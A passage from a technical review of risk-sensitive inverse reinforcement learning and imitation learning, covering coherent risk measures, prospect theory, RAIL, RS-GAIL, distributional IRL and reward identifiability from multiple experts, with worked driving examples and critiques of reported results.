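Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, assume that the expert uses some coherent risk measure, a family that includes both the average and CVaR. A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number. It is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- A plan that never costs more than another, however things turn out, is no riskier.
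- Adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the risk by exactly that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Taking on two risks together is no riskier than the sum of the two separately, so diversifying never hurts.

Every coherent risk measure is equivalent to a set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope. The expert judges a choice by its highest average cost under any distribution in the set. A risk-neutral expert's envelope contains only the true distribution, while the most cautious expert's contains every possible distribution. The envelope for CVaR at 50% contains the distributions that at most double the probability of any outcome. The driver who judges by the worst half of outcomes therefore acts as if jams occurred on 40% of evenings instead of 20%.

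The envelope can also represent an expert who doesn't know the odds. Singh and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other 100 in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the known urn whether red or black pays $10. No single belief about the unknown urn explains both choices, but a range of beliefs does, if people judge each bet by the least favourable belief in that range.

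The simplest version of the method assumes that the observer knows the cost function and only has to find the envelope. Suppose a driver chooses a following gap u between 0 and 1, and the cost is u² if the car ahead keeps going and (1 − u)² if it brakes. A driver who thinks the car will brake with probability v does best with u = v. If the driver chooses 0.4, the highest probability of braking in the envelope is 0.4, because a driver who feared a higher one would have chosen a larger gap. A driver who considers every probability from 0.1 to 0.4 also chooses 0.4, so the choice doesn't reveal the lower end of the envelope.

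The general algorithm starts with every possible distribution. For each demonstration, it solves a linear program and removes the distributions under which the expert's action would look too costly. The remaining set always contains the true envelope. Singh and colleagues prove that this set eventually predicts the expert's actions exactly if costs are strictly convex in the action and the demonstrations cover the state space densely. The result guarantees only the actions, and Singh and colleagues say the algorithm may not recover the true envelope. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless cite it as an identifiability result.

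If the cost is also unknown, behaviour again cannot separate aversion to risk from a different reward. Suppose the true probability that the car ahead brakes is 0.3. The gap of 0.4 could come from a risk-averse driver who plans for a probability of 0.4, or from a risk-neutral driver who gives 1.56 times as much weight to the cost of too small a gap.

Singh and colleagues write the cost as a weighted sum of known features. Each equation then contains products of a probability and a feature weight, and their method treats every product as a separate unknown. This keeps the problem linear and is enough to predict actions conservatively. Adding up the products in different ways gives separate estimates of the weights and the envelope. These estimates are only approximate because the method doesn't require the unknowns to factor into probabilities and weights. In a simulated system with three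 features, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones after 200 demonstrations.

### Following an erratic driver

For sequential decisions, Singh and colleagues fit the feature weights and the shape of the envelope by maximum likelihood. They assume that the expert is exponentially more likely to choose manoeuvres with a lower assessed risk. This version does not keep the guarantees of the single-step method.

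They tested it on ten people in a driving simulator. Each had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car ahead randomly held its course, accelerated or braked, with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. Each drove for one minute to practise, one minute for training data and one minute for test data. They compared their method with a risk-neutral model that used the same cost features and the true probabilities.

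The risk-sensitive model reduced the average error in predicted following distance for all ten participants, by 2.6% to 22.0%, with a mean reduction of about 11%. Its predictions of speed relative to the car ahead ranged from 0.3% worse to 23.1% better.

The gains were largest for a participant who stayed about six car lengths behind. This participant's inferred envelope put the probability of braking between about 0.5 and 0.85, although the true probability was 0.3. Another participant stayed about three car lengths behind and had a close to risk-neutral envelope, and the two models predicted this person's driving about equally well.

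Singh and colleagues argue that changing the cost weights can't replace the risk measure. For the participant who stayed far back, they call the weights in the two models extremely similar, although the weight on getting too close is 0.092 in one and 0.047 in the other. For another cautious participant, the weights differ much more:

| Feature of the cost | Risk-sensitive model | Risk-neutral model |
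|---|---|---|
| Getting too close | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Falling too far behind | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Difference in speed | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The same minute of driving therefore leads to very different conclusions about what this participant wants, depending on the assumed attitude to risk. The risk-sensitive model predicted their following distance 13.3% better, which is a reason to prefer its weights, but nobody knows the true weights.

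It is also unclear whether the envelopes measure aversion to risk. Nobody told the participants how often the car would brake, so someone might have stayed back because they overestimated the chance of braking. A risk-neutral driver with a mistaken belief also has a shifted envelope, which contains a single wrong distribution. A risk-neutral model with adjustable probabilities would have been a better comparison because it could have shown how much of the improvement came from beliefs alone.

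### Gains and losses

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take their model of the expert from behavioural economics. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point y₀, such as what they expected. The usual value function is

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} k_+\,(y-y_0)^{\zeta_+} & \text{if } y > y_0\\ -k_-\,(y_0-y)^{\zeta_-} & \text{if } y \le y_0 \end{cases}$$

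When k₋ is larger than k₊, a loss lowers the expert's utility more than an equal gain raises it. Exponents below 1 make the expert risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. Ratliff and Mazumdar describe this combination as the typical finding in experiments with one-off decisions. A single concave utility function can't represent it.

They apply v to the surprise at each step, the difference between how well things turned out and what the expert expected. The Q-value is the expectation that solves

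$$E\big[v\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)\big] = v_0.$$

If v(y) = y and v₀ = 0, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. Suppose instead that losses count three times as much as gains, the exponents are 1, and y₀ and v₀ are both zero. The commuter's ring road is then worth −3.83. Relative to that value, a clear evening is a gain of 1.93 and a jam is a loss of 2.57, and these balance once weighted, since 0.8 × 1.93 ≈ 0.2 × 3 × 2.57. This driver takes the back streets. So does a risk-neutral driver who puts a jam at −11.7, for whom the ring road is also worth −3.83.

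Ratliff and Mazumdar choose the form of the value function in advance and fit its parameters to the observed behaviour by gradient descent. In their ride-sharing example, they build the passengers' rewards from a company's prices and travel times, so they don't have to infer the rewards from the passengers' choices. Singh and colleagues object that the right form is hard to know beforehand, and that every gradient step requires solving the forward problem again. But having few parameters also helps, because each has a clear meaning and there are fewer ways to explain the same choices.

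### Learning a utility when the reward is known

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) assume that the expert maximises the average of U(total reward), where U is continuous and strictly increasing. They distinguish three problems: learning U when the reward is known, learning the reward when U is known, and learning both. They solve the first and leave joint learning for future work.

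Applying U to the total reward makes choices depend on past rewards. In the paper's example, a person chooses between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Someone who has already earned €1,000 may gamble, while someone with nothing takes the €50. A risk-neutral expert with an ordinary reward would make the same choice in both cases, so this dependence on past earnings could help to separate utility from reward. However, a reward that can depend on the whole history can produce the same behaviour if it is zero until the end and then equals U(total).

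The axioms for coherent risk measures don't allow such a change of mind if the person applies the measure to the total at the moment of choice, because an extra €1,000 in every outcome changes the assessed risk of both options by the same amount. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members what they would do in a five-step task with monetary rewards, and 10 gave answers that depended on the money collected so far. This is some evidence for their model over one that ignores past earnings, but the group is small, and a reference point that moves with earnings could produce similar answers.

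If the dynamics are deterministic, every strictly increasing U leads to the same behaviour, so demonstrations reveal nothing about the expert's attitude to risk. With random dynamics, one environment still isn't enough. In one of their proofs, a *wide* gamble pays 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal chances, and a *narrow* one pays 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chances. The expert takes the wide gamble. These two utilities both explain the choice:

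| Total reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Utility 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

If the narrow gamble is replaced with a 30% chance of 1 and otherwise nothing, the new gamble is worth 0.597 under either utility. The wide gamble is worth 0.505 under utility 1 and 0.748 under utility 2, so the agent would choose the new gamble under utility 1 and the wide one under utility 2. Lazzati and Metelli show that changing the rewards can cause the same problem. Even in the original environment, a policy can be nearly optimal under one compatible utility and very poor under another.

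Demonstrations from every possible environment would determine U exactly. The proof uses what economists call standard gambles, in which the observer varies the odds until the expert is indifferent between a sure amount and a gamble. Suppose U(0) = 0 and U(1) = 1. If the expert is indifferent between a sure 0.5 and a 70% chance of 1, then U(0.5) must be 0.7. Repeating this for other amounts gives the whole curve. But the result requires infinitely many environments, an expert who reveals every tie, and a known reward. A risk-neutral expert for whom the 0.5 was worth 0.7 would be indifferent between the same two options.

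Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms for finite data. One tests whether a proposed utility is compatible with the demonstrations, and the other finds a compatible utility. Neither can distinguish between utilities that fit the demonstrations equally well.

### Choosing the questions

If demonstrations from varied environments help, the observer can save effort by choosing the environments. In 2019, Rui Chen and co-authors extended the approach of Singh and colleagues in this direction with an active learning method. According to Cheng and colleagues, the method can ask the expert for additional demonstrations, which makes inference more efficient.

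Cheng and colleagues let the observer design the environment. In the one-step version, the observer sets the probability that each action leads to each state, sees which action the expert picks, and uses that choice to set the next probabilities. The observer knows neither the cost of each state nor the expert's risk measure, but the risk measure must be a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels, such as half the overall average cost and half the average over the worst tenth of outcomes. In the infinite-horizon version, the observer doesn't know the discount factor either.

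The main restriction is that the observer must start with a finite list of candidates that includes the truth, where each candidate is a complete combination of these unknowns. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, any two candidates would lead to different behaviour in *some* environment. The observer gives each candidate a weight, which falls when the expert's choices would be serious mistakes if that candidate were true. Because the weight falls gradually, an expert's occasional slip doesn't eliminate the true candidate. With enough randomly designed questions, the weight concentrates on the true candidate, and in simulations this happened significantly faster with questions designed by their algorithm.

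Whether an observer can tell experts A and B apart depends on the choices offered. If they are the only two candidates, a choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of the prize doesn't distinguish them, but a choice between a sure 2.5 and a certain prize does. That second choice wouldn't be enough if the candidates also included a risk-neutral expert who values the prize at 3 and losing at −3, because this expert agrees with A on every choice between a sure positive amount and some chance of the prize. To separate these two, the observer could offer a sure 1.5 against a gamble with equal chances of 1 and the prize. A values the gamble at 1 and refuses it, while the risk-neutral expert values it at 2 and accepts.

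Cheng and colleagues say they use a finite list mainly for simplicity, and that the identifiability of coherent risk measures in inverse reinforcement learning was still largely unresolved in 2023. They suggest automated investment advice as an application, where outcomes are sums of money and the cost can be the amount lost. The adviser then only has to ask which of two random losses the client would rather accept.

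## How can adversarial training match an expert who avoids rare disasters?

An adversarial learner can try to copy an expert's caution without knowing whether that caution comes from risk aversion or from the reward. GAIL isn't designed to copy caution. It trains the learner to visit each state-action pair as often as the expert does, and matching those frequencies also matches the expert's average reward, but not always the share of runs that go badly wrong.

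### Same averages, different tails

Consider a task with two rounds, each with a choice that costs either 0 or 1. The state looks the same in both rounds, so it doesn't record the first choice. All three of these agents make the costly choice half the time:

| Agent | Total cost | Average over the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses independently each time | 0, 1 or 2, with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 | 1.5 |
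| Repeats its first choice | 0 or 2, with equal chances | 2 |
| Switches after its first choice | Always 1 | 1 |

The three agents have the same occupancy measure, so a discriminator that takes single state-action pairs as input can't distinguish them. Yet their CVaR at 50%, the average over the worst half of cases, ranges from 1 to 2.

If the expert and the learner both choose actions from the current state alone, a learner that exactly matches the expert's occupancy measure also has the same probability of rare disasters. Equal occupancy measures then mean equal policies, so every trajectory is equally likely for both agents. The probability of disaster can differ when the match is only approximate or when the expert uses memory.

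A small mismatch between the learner and the expert can make a large difference in the worst runs. Suppose the expert never takes an action with a cost of 1, but the learner takes it in 5% of runs. Their average costs differ by only 0.05, but over the worst 5% of runs the difference is 1, which is 20 times as much. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) prove more generally that when two occupancy measures are a distance δ apart, the gap in CVaR at level α can be δ/α or more.

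A policy without memory can fail to match a cautious expert, who may take fewer risks after high early costs. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures this error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement, counted as probability times distance, needed to turn one distribution into another. The agent that switches always has a total cost of 1, and the closest memoryless copy is 0.5 away. A policy that knew which round it was in could match that total by always choosing a cost of 0 first and 1 second. But Lazzati and Metelli prove that in one three-step task, even policies that know the round stay at least 0.5 away from the expert.

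### RAIL

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, compared GAIL's runs with the expert's on simulated robots and found that GAIL often had more very costly runs. Their method, risk-averse imitation learning, adds a penalty on the learner's tail to GAIL's objective:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; E_{\pi_E}[\log D] + E_{\pi}[\log(1-D)] - H(\pi) + \lambda\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C_D)$$

C_D is the discounted total cost of one of the learner's trajectories. A step has a higher cost when the discriminator assigns a higher probability that it came from the learner. λ is the weight on the CVaR term.

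Each round of training starts by running the current policy, and then takes three gradient steps:

1. Change the discriminator to increase the objective.
2. Change the policy to decrease it, using trust region policy optimisation as GAIL does. The CVaR term adds a penalty for trajectories that cost more than a threshold ν, in proportion to the excess.
3. Adjust ν. It rises if more than a fraction α of trajectories exceed it and falls if fewer do, so it settles at the edge of the worst fraction.

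The published gradient for the discriminator seems to contain an error. Lacotte and colleagues point out that it is a single number, because the derivation treats the cost as one quantity instead of a function with a separate value for each state and action. They corrected this when they reimplemented the method.

Santara and colleagues tested RAIL on five robot tasks, with between 18 and 240 expert trajectories, and chose λ separately for each task. These are the average true costs over the worst tenth of runs, so lower is better:

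| | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −2675 | −1348 | −3728 |
| Half-Cheetah | −3357 | −2221 | −2946 |
| Walker | −2311 | −3359 | −3940 |
| Humanoid | −4591 | −1299 | −4640 |

RAIL had a better tail than GAIL on all five tasks. However, each figure comes from 50 runs, so the worst tenth is only five runs. On Walker, GAIL already had a better tail than the expert. Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code and didn't find such poor tails. They add that these tasks are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

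RAIL reduces the learner's risk "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences", as Santara and colleagues put it. This is useful if the expert's worst runs are accidents, but it doesn't imitate the expert's attitude to risk. On Hopper, a learner that copied the expert faithfully would have done worse than RAIL in its worst runs.

RAIL's objective can even penalise an exact copy of the expert, so such a copy is no longer guaranteed to be the best policy. Suppose an expert driver always takes the ring road, which jams on 20% of evenings, and the learner does the same. If α is 50% and λ is 0.5, the CVaR term raises the weight on the learner's jams to about 27%. RAIL compares this with the expert's unweighted 20%, so the two don't match even though the learner and the expert drive identically.

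RAIL produces only a policy. The designer chooses α and λ, so they are not evidence about the expert, and the discriminator's output still depends on the current learner. RAIL's costs also measure how different a run looks from the expert's behavior, which may not match how much harm the run does.

### RS-GAIL

Lacotte and colleagues ask for something closer to imitation. Their learner should minimise its average cost while keeping its CVaR no higher than the expert's. They turn this constraint into a penalty with weight λ, so the learner has to do at least as well as the expert on the mean plus λ times CVaR. Since the true cost is unknown, an adversary picks the cost function f that makes the learner look worst relative to the expert:

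$$\sup_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\min_{\pi}\,\sup_{f}\; E[C_f^{\pi}] - E[C_f^{\pi_E}] + \lambda\big(\text{CVaR}_\alpha[C_f^{\pi}] - \text{CVaR}_\alpha[C_f^{\pi_E}]\big)$$

C_f is the total cost of a trajectory under f. The full objective also has an entropy bonus for the policy and a penalty on f, as in GAIL.

The risk envelope for CVaR contains every reweighting that makes no trajectory more than 1/α times as probable. Each reweighting produces its own distorted occupancy measure, so a policy now corresponds to a set of measures. Lacotte and colleagues prove that the adversary's problem amounts to comparing the learner's set with the expert's. Each measure in the learner's set should be close to one in the expert's. In the ring road example, the expert's set also contains a measure with jams on 27% of evenings, so a learner that copies the expert exactly now matches.

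The comparison is deliberately one-sided. In the two-round task with α at 50%, the average number of costly choices can vary over these ranges under pure CVaR reweighting:

- 0.5 to 1.5 for the agent that chooses independently
- 0 to 2 for the agent that repeats its first choice
- exactly 1 for the agent that switches

A learner that makes each choice independently passes if the expert repeats its first choice, because the learner's range lies inside the expert's. Passing is the right result if the aim is to do at least as well as the expert. If the expert switches instead, this learner fails, as does every other memoryless learner. RS-GAIL can detect this failure but can't correct it, because its policies are memoryless. Lazzati and Metelli make the same objection to RAIL, since the best policy for CVaR generally depends on what has happened so far.

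The algorithm has two versions. The Jensen-Shannon version keeps GAIL's discriminator but replaces each of the two averages in its objective with the mean of the trajectory totals plus λ times their CVaR. The Wasserstein version instead uses a cost function that can't change too quickly between similar state-action pairs, and enforces this by limiting the size of the network's weights.

Neither version of RS-GAIL recovers a reward, for the same reason that GAIL doesn't. When the learner copies the expert exactly, the Jensen-Shannon discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, and the Wasserstein gap is zero for every cost function. RS-GAIL doesn't infer the expert's attitude to risk either. The designer fixes α, and although the algorithm tries several values of λ, a high λ shows that the constraint is hard to meet, which depends on the learner as much as on the expert.

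Lacotte and colleagues added noise to four standard control tasks and gave each method 100 expert trajectories. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, one push in five to the left had a random strength between zero and eight times the usual force. These are the combined costs, the mean plus λ times CVaR over the worst 30% of runs, averaged over ten seeds:

| | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL (Jensen-Shannon) |
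|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −479 | −350 | −398 | −425 |
| Pendulum | 362 | 1656 | 1973 | 1616 |
| Hopper | −6375 | −5673 | −5895 | −5882 |
| Walker | −7973 | −6809 | −7194 | −7226 |

A high average can hide poor performance in the worst runs. On CartPole, GAIL reached 89% of the expert's mean performance but only 37% of the expert's performance over the worst 30% of runs. On that second measure, RAIL reached 55% and RS-GAIL reached 71%.

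The other results are less clear. On Pendulum, every method was far from the expert. On Hopper, RAIL's combined score was slightly better than RS-GAIL's, although the paper describes RS-GAIL as having the best risk-sensitive performance there. The differences on Hopper and Walker were also well within the margins of error. Lacotte and colleagues report a significant advantage for RS-GAIL when they average only the ten best policies from late in training, but they select those ten separately for each criterion, which makes every method look better than it is. Even then, RAIL's combined score on Hopper was still slightly better.

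The experts on Hopper and Walker had learned the ordinary, noiseless versions of the tasks and were not risk-averse, so those two tests can't show that RS-GAIL copies caution. The Wasserstein version of RS-GAIL ran only on CartPole, where its combined score of −312 (lower is better) beat the −290 of a Wasserstein version of GAIL but not the scores of the Jensen-Shannon methods. Lacotte and colleagues suspect that limiting the weights of such small networks made them too inflexible.

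### Copying the whole distribution

CVaR at one level describes only part of how an expert weighs good runs against bad ones, so Lazzati and Metelli try to match the expert's entire distribution of total reward. If the Wasserstein distance between the learner's distribution and the expert's is at most ε, their averages differ by at most ε, and their CVaRs at level α by at most ε/α. For example, a distance of 0.1 keeps the learner's average over its worst tenth of runs within 1 of the expert's.

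Matching exact probabilities can take a very large amount of data, which is the reason for choosing the Wasserstein distance instead. In one construction with 11 states and 10 steps, nearly a billion expert trajectories would still leave a substantial error in total variation distance, even for a learner that knows the reward and the dynamics.

Most of Lazzati and Metelli's results assume a known reward, so the copy can keep track of how much reward it has collected so far. They prove that this one extra number is enough to reproduce any expert's distribution of total reward. The copy takes each action as often as the expert does, on average, in the same state, at the same step and with the same accumulated reward. In the two-round task, a copy of the agent that switches would see in the second round how much reward it had collected in the first, and choose accordingly.

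Their simplest algorithm estimates this policy by counting. To keep the table small, it rounds each step's reward to a multiple of θ, which adds an error of at most θ times the number of steps. With 100 steps and θ = 0.001, the error is at most 0.1, but the algorithm has to distinguish up to about 100,000 levels of accumulated reward.

When the reward is unknown, the problem becomes a game like GAIL's:

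$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{r}\; W(\eta_r^{\pi},\, \eta_r^{\pi_E})$$

Here η is the distribution of total reward and W is the Wasserstein distance. The adversary looks for the reward under which the two distributions differ most. The method requires known dynamics and assumes an oracle that solves the hard part of the optimisation, so it is not yet a practical replacement for GAIL. Its policy is safe to use because it matches the expert under every reward, so the method doesn't need to identify the right reward or describe the expert's attitude to risk.

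### A distribution over rewards

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do try to learn a reward. They model the reward for a given state and action as random and learn its distribution from a fixed log of demonstrations, without running the policy in the environment.

They compare the expert with the learner using first-order stochastic dominance. A random return X dominates Y if, for every threshold z, X is no more likely than Y to be at or below z. Equivalently, anyone who prefers more reward to less likes X at least as much as Y, whatever their attitude to risk. If X dominates Y, its mean is at least as high, but X can have a higher mean without dominating Y.

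Wu and colleagues look for a reward under which the expert's return dominates the learner's, and penalise violations:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\;\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[F_E(z) - F_\pi(z)\big]_+\,dz + H(\pi) + \psi(r)$$

F_E(z) and F_π(z) are the probabilities that the expert's and the learner's returns are at most z, and the brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. The integral also equals the average amount by which the learner's return exceeds the expert's at each quantile, counting quantiles where it doesn't as zero.

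Suppose the expert takes a guaranteed 1.9 and the learner takes a gamble with equal chances of 1 and 3. The learner's mean is only 0.1 higher, but in the better half of its outcomes it is ahead by 1.1, so the violation is half of that, 0.55. Lowering the gamble's higher payoff from 3 to 2.8 would equalise the means, but that payoff would have to fall to 1.9 to remove the violation completely.

At that point, though, a risk-neutral expert would take the sure reward too, because the new reward already accounts for any caution the expert had. By definition, if the expert's return dominates every alternative, we don't need risk aversion to explain its choices. The criterion uses more of the return distribution than an average does, but it doesn't separate the expert's risk aversion from its reward.

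A neural network gives the mean, spread and, in one version, skewness of the reward for each state and action. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Sample part of the expert's data.
2. Draw random rewards for the expert's actions and for the learner's, and add them up into returns.
3. Train a critic to predict the quantiles of the learner's return.
4. Improve the policy's CVaR plus entropy. Unless stated otherwise, CVaR covers the worst 5% of outcomes.
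5. Adjust the reward distribution to reduce the dominance violation, with a penalty for moving away from a prior.

In step 2, the learner chooses new actions, but in states taken from the expert's log, so the summed returns can't show where the learner's own mistakes would have led.

This resembles GAIL in that a policy tries to do better than the expert under the current reward, and the reward then changes to put the expert ahead again. But there is no classifier, and the policy and reward are no longer trained on the same objective. Wu and colleagues found the policy's optimization problem in the original game intractable, so they had the policy optimize CVaR instead. They prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point of the reward's loss if it solves each policy step exactly. The proof does not establish whether the reward at that point is the expert's.

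If the learner matched the expert exactly, the violation would be zero under every reward distribution, and the choice among them would depend only on the prior. Wu and colleagues accept that demonstrations alone don't identify a unique reward. They recover a compatible distribution that depends on the prior, the chosen family of distributions and the dominance criterion. Their method takes the attitude to risk as an input, and they leave learning it from demonstrations for future work. They report that the exact risk measure matters little as long as it is not too far from the expert's.

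The first test was a 5-by-5 grid with two goals. The reward at one goal was reliable, and the reward at the other had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method found both goals and the variance at the second, which a Bayesian method that matches averages missed.

That result depends on the assumed risk measure. Suppose an agent considers only the worst 5% of outcomes. It values a goal whose reward is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 at 1 − 2.06 = −1.06. It values a goal that always gives a reward of −1.06 the same, so we can't tell the two rewards apart from its choices. But a risk-neutral agent trained on the first reward would value the goal at 1, and one trained on the second would avoid it.

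The second test compared the learned rewards with independently measured dopamine levels, which earlier work had linked to reward, in 159 recorded sequences of freely moving mice. The average learned reward for each behaviour correlated with the average dopamine level at about 0.3, better than the deterministic and Bayesian alternatives. The version with skewed rewards also matched the shape of the dopamine distribution more closely than the Bayesian method did. Wu and colleagues chose that version because they expected skewed signals, though they describe the skew as leftward in one place and rightward in another. The correlation is some evidence that the learned rewards reflect more than the prior, but it is weak, and dopamine does not directly measure what a mouse wants.

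For the robot tests, they added rare penalties for unsafe movement. Half-Cheetah, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit. The experts had learned to avoid a bad CVaR, and each method received ten demonstrations. ValueDICE is an offline imitation method that works with average returns. The scores are averages over five seeds:

| | Expert | Wu and colleagues | Behavioural cloning | ValueDICE |
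|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 3540 | 3469 | 2828 | 1259 |
| Hopper | 892 | 886 | 346 | 260 |
| Walker2d | 1478 | 1526 | 1321 | 798 |

This is strong imitation from little data. An ablation on Half-Cheetah suggests that much of this performance comes from the dominance criterion. Replacing dominance with matched means reduced the score to 0.22, on a scale where the worst variant scores 0 and the full method scores 1. These scores don't measure the tails of the return distribution, but Wu and colleagues also compared returns across 200 runs on Half-Cheetah and found that the distribution of their method's returns was closer to the expert's than the Bayesian method's was.

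They report a correlation of 0.92 between the returns predicted by their learned reward and the true returns on Half-Cheetah, and call the learned reward an accurate proxy for the true reward. That claim is too strong, because potential shaping can leave such a correlation high while changing which action is best under new dynamics. In the robot tests, they never retrain a policy on the learned reward after changing the robot or its surroundings, so the results don't show whether the reward transfers.

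## What can be done about the ambiguity that remains?

An observer can either gather demonstrations that reveal more about the reward or accept the ambiguity and choose a policy that performs acceptably under every reward that is still possible.

### Watching after the roadworks

The roadworks on the ring road, used so far to test for wrong rewards, also provide data if the observer keeps watching. Suppose the observer knows every reward except those for a clear ring road, c, and for a jam, j. From the old commute, the observer can infer only that 0.8c + 0.2j = −2. After the roadworks, the driver still takes the ring road on 14% of evenings. The gap between the Q-values is then log(0.14/0.86) ≈ −1.8, which gives 0.2c + 0.8j = −5. Only the true rewards, c = −1 and j = −6, satisfy both equations.

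Shaping cancels only under the dynamics and discount factor for which someone calculated it. A change to the reward can therefore escape notice in two environments only if it counts as shaping in both. For soft-optimal experts, that means there are two functions of the state, w and w̃, with

$$w(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s'|s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P_2(s'|s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

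for every state and action. Constant functions always solve these equations. Cao and colleagues prove that if there are no other solutions, two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, they put the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, then stack the results for all actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns, and the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if its rank is 2n − 1, the highest possible. All 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions passed, each with a rank of 35. A 100-square grid also passed when the agent's moves went astray at random 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other.

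In the three-state process, rerouting b to X rules out the shaped reward that gives 9 for b and −1 for each step in Y, because an expert with that reward would take the rerouted b almost every time, and the real expert takes it only 27% of the time. The reward still isn't unique. The process has four rewards, and each environment alone leaves three free numbers, so any two environments together leave at least two. Here one is the usual constant and the other is an extra reward for being in S, which doesn't affect behavior if the agent never returns there. A third environment in which X leads back to S would determine that extra reward. When every state offers at least two actions, two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

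Environments that barely differ still satisfy the condition, but they are of little practical use. If jams rose only from 20% to 21% of evenings, an error of 0.01 in the measured gap between the routes would shift the inferred difference between a jam and a clear road by 1.1. After the real roadworks, the same error shifts it by 0.02. Errors in the estimated dynamics can also make the rank look higher than it is. As a safety margin, Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated stack to exceed the error in the transition matrices by a certain factor, about 2.8 with five actions and discount factors of 0.9.

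### A more impatient expert

The second expert can also act in the same environment with a different discount factor. Under the shaped reward, an expert with a discount factor of 0.8 would value b at 9 + 0.8 × (−5) = 5 and a at 1, and would take b 98% of the time. Under the true reward, this expert would take b 27% of the time, the same as the more patient expert.

Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough only if the actions satisfy the same condition that makes a state-only reward unique in a single environment. The ferry that always crosses the river fails this condition, whatever the pilot's discount factor.

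The observer has to know both experts' discount factors and be sure that the two want the same thing, which may be the harder requirement. A student and a pensioner probably differ in patience, but they may also differ in how much they mind a traffic jam. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert in an environment that changes over time, as in the roadworks example, which makes a shared reward more plausible.

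### What no number of environments reveals

Suppose the driver's state includes whether it is raining. An extra reward of 5 for every rainy evening adds the same amount to the value of every policy, because the driver can't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if it evolves regardless of the actions and the other variables. They prove that when the state includes an exogenous variable, observing any number of experts can't determine the reward, even if the chance of rain differs between environments.

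This ambiguity is less serious than it sounds, since we can predict the driver's route without knowing whether the driver likes rain. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned in some environments will work in another if and only if watching an expert in the new environment would remove none of the remaining ambiguity. In a grid where a random wind pushed the agent around, four experts under different winds were enough to meet this condition. The reward was still not unique, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced.

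Known features can remove this ambiguity too. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, productivity changes regardless of what the firm does, and the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward up to an added constant. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment. With that assumption, two experts were enough to determine all three weights exactly. No weighted sum of these features is constant, so no uncertainty about an added constant remained.

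### Learning from worse drivers

Observers can often watch experts of different skill, such as a racing team's professionals and trainees. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study what the weaker experts reveal about the reward when the best expert is exactly optimal. They assume that the observer knows an upper bound ξ on how much value each weaker expert loses relative to the best one, from any starting state.

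In the three-state process, suppose the best expert takes a and a weaker one takes b, losing at most 0.5. The gap between the two actions is then between 0 and 0.5. If the reward depends only on the state, the reward in X can exceed the reward in Y by at most 0.056 per step, which excludes the earlier candidate reward of 3 in X and −500 in Y. If the weaker expert takes b half of the time, the same loss allows a gap of up to 1. A weaker expert who always takes a doesn't narrow the range of possible gaps.

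The weaker experts limit only how bad the best expert's unused actions can be. Poiani and colleagues show that the shaping term stays as free as before, apart from a general limit on the size of rewards. Adding weaker experts therefore narrows the range of rewards that an exactly optimal expert leaves open, but it adds nothing when the expert is soft-optimal, because that expert's mistakes already show exactly how much worse the other actions are. It also requires more data, especially when the weaker experts choose their actions very randomly.

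It is unclear how to obtain the bound ξ. A racing team can measure how many seconds a trainee loses per lap, but it can convert that time into a loss in reward only if it already knows how much a second matters to the driver.

### Designing the experiment

If some environments reveal more than others, an observer who can choose them should do so. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first assume that the observer can set the dynamics freely. The agent is exactly optimal and its reward depends only on the state. Their procedure has two stages:

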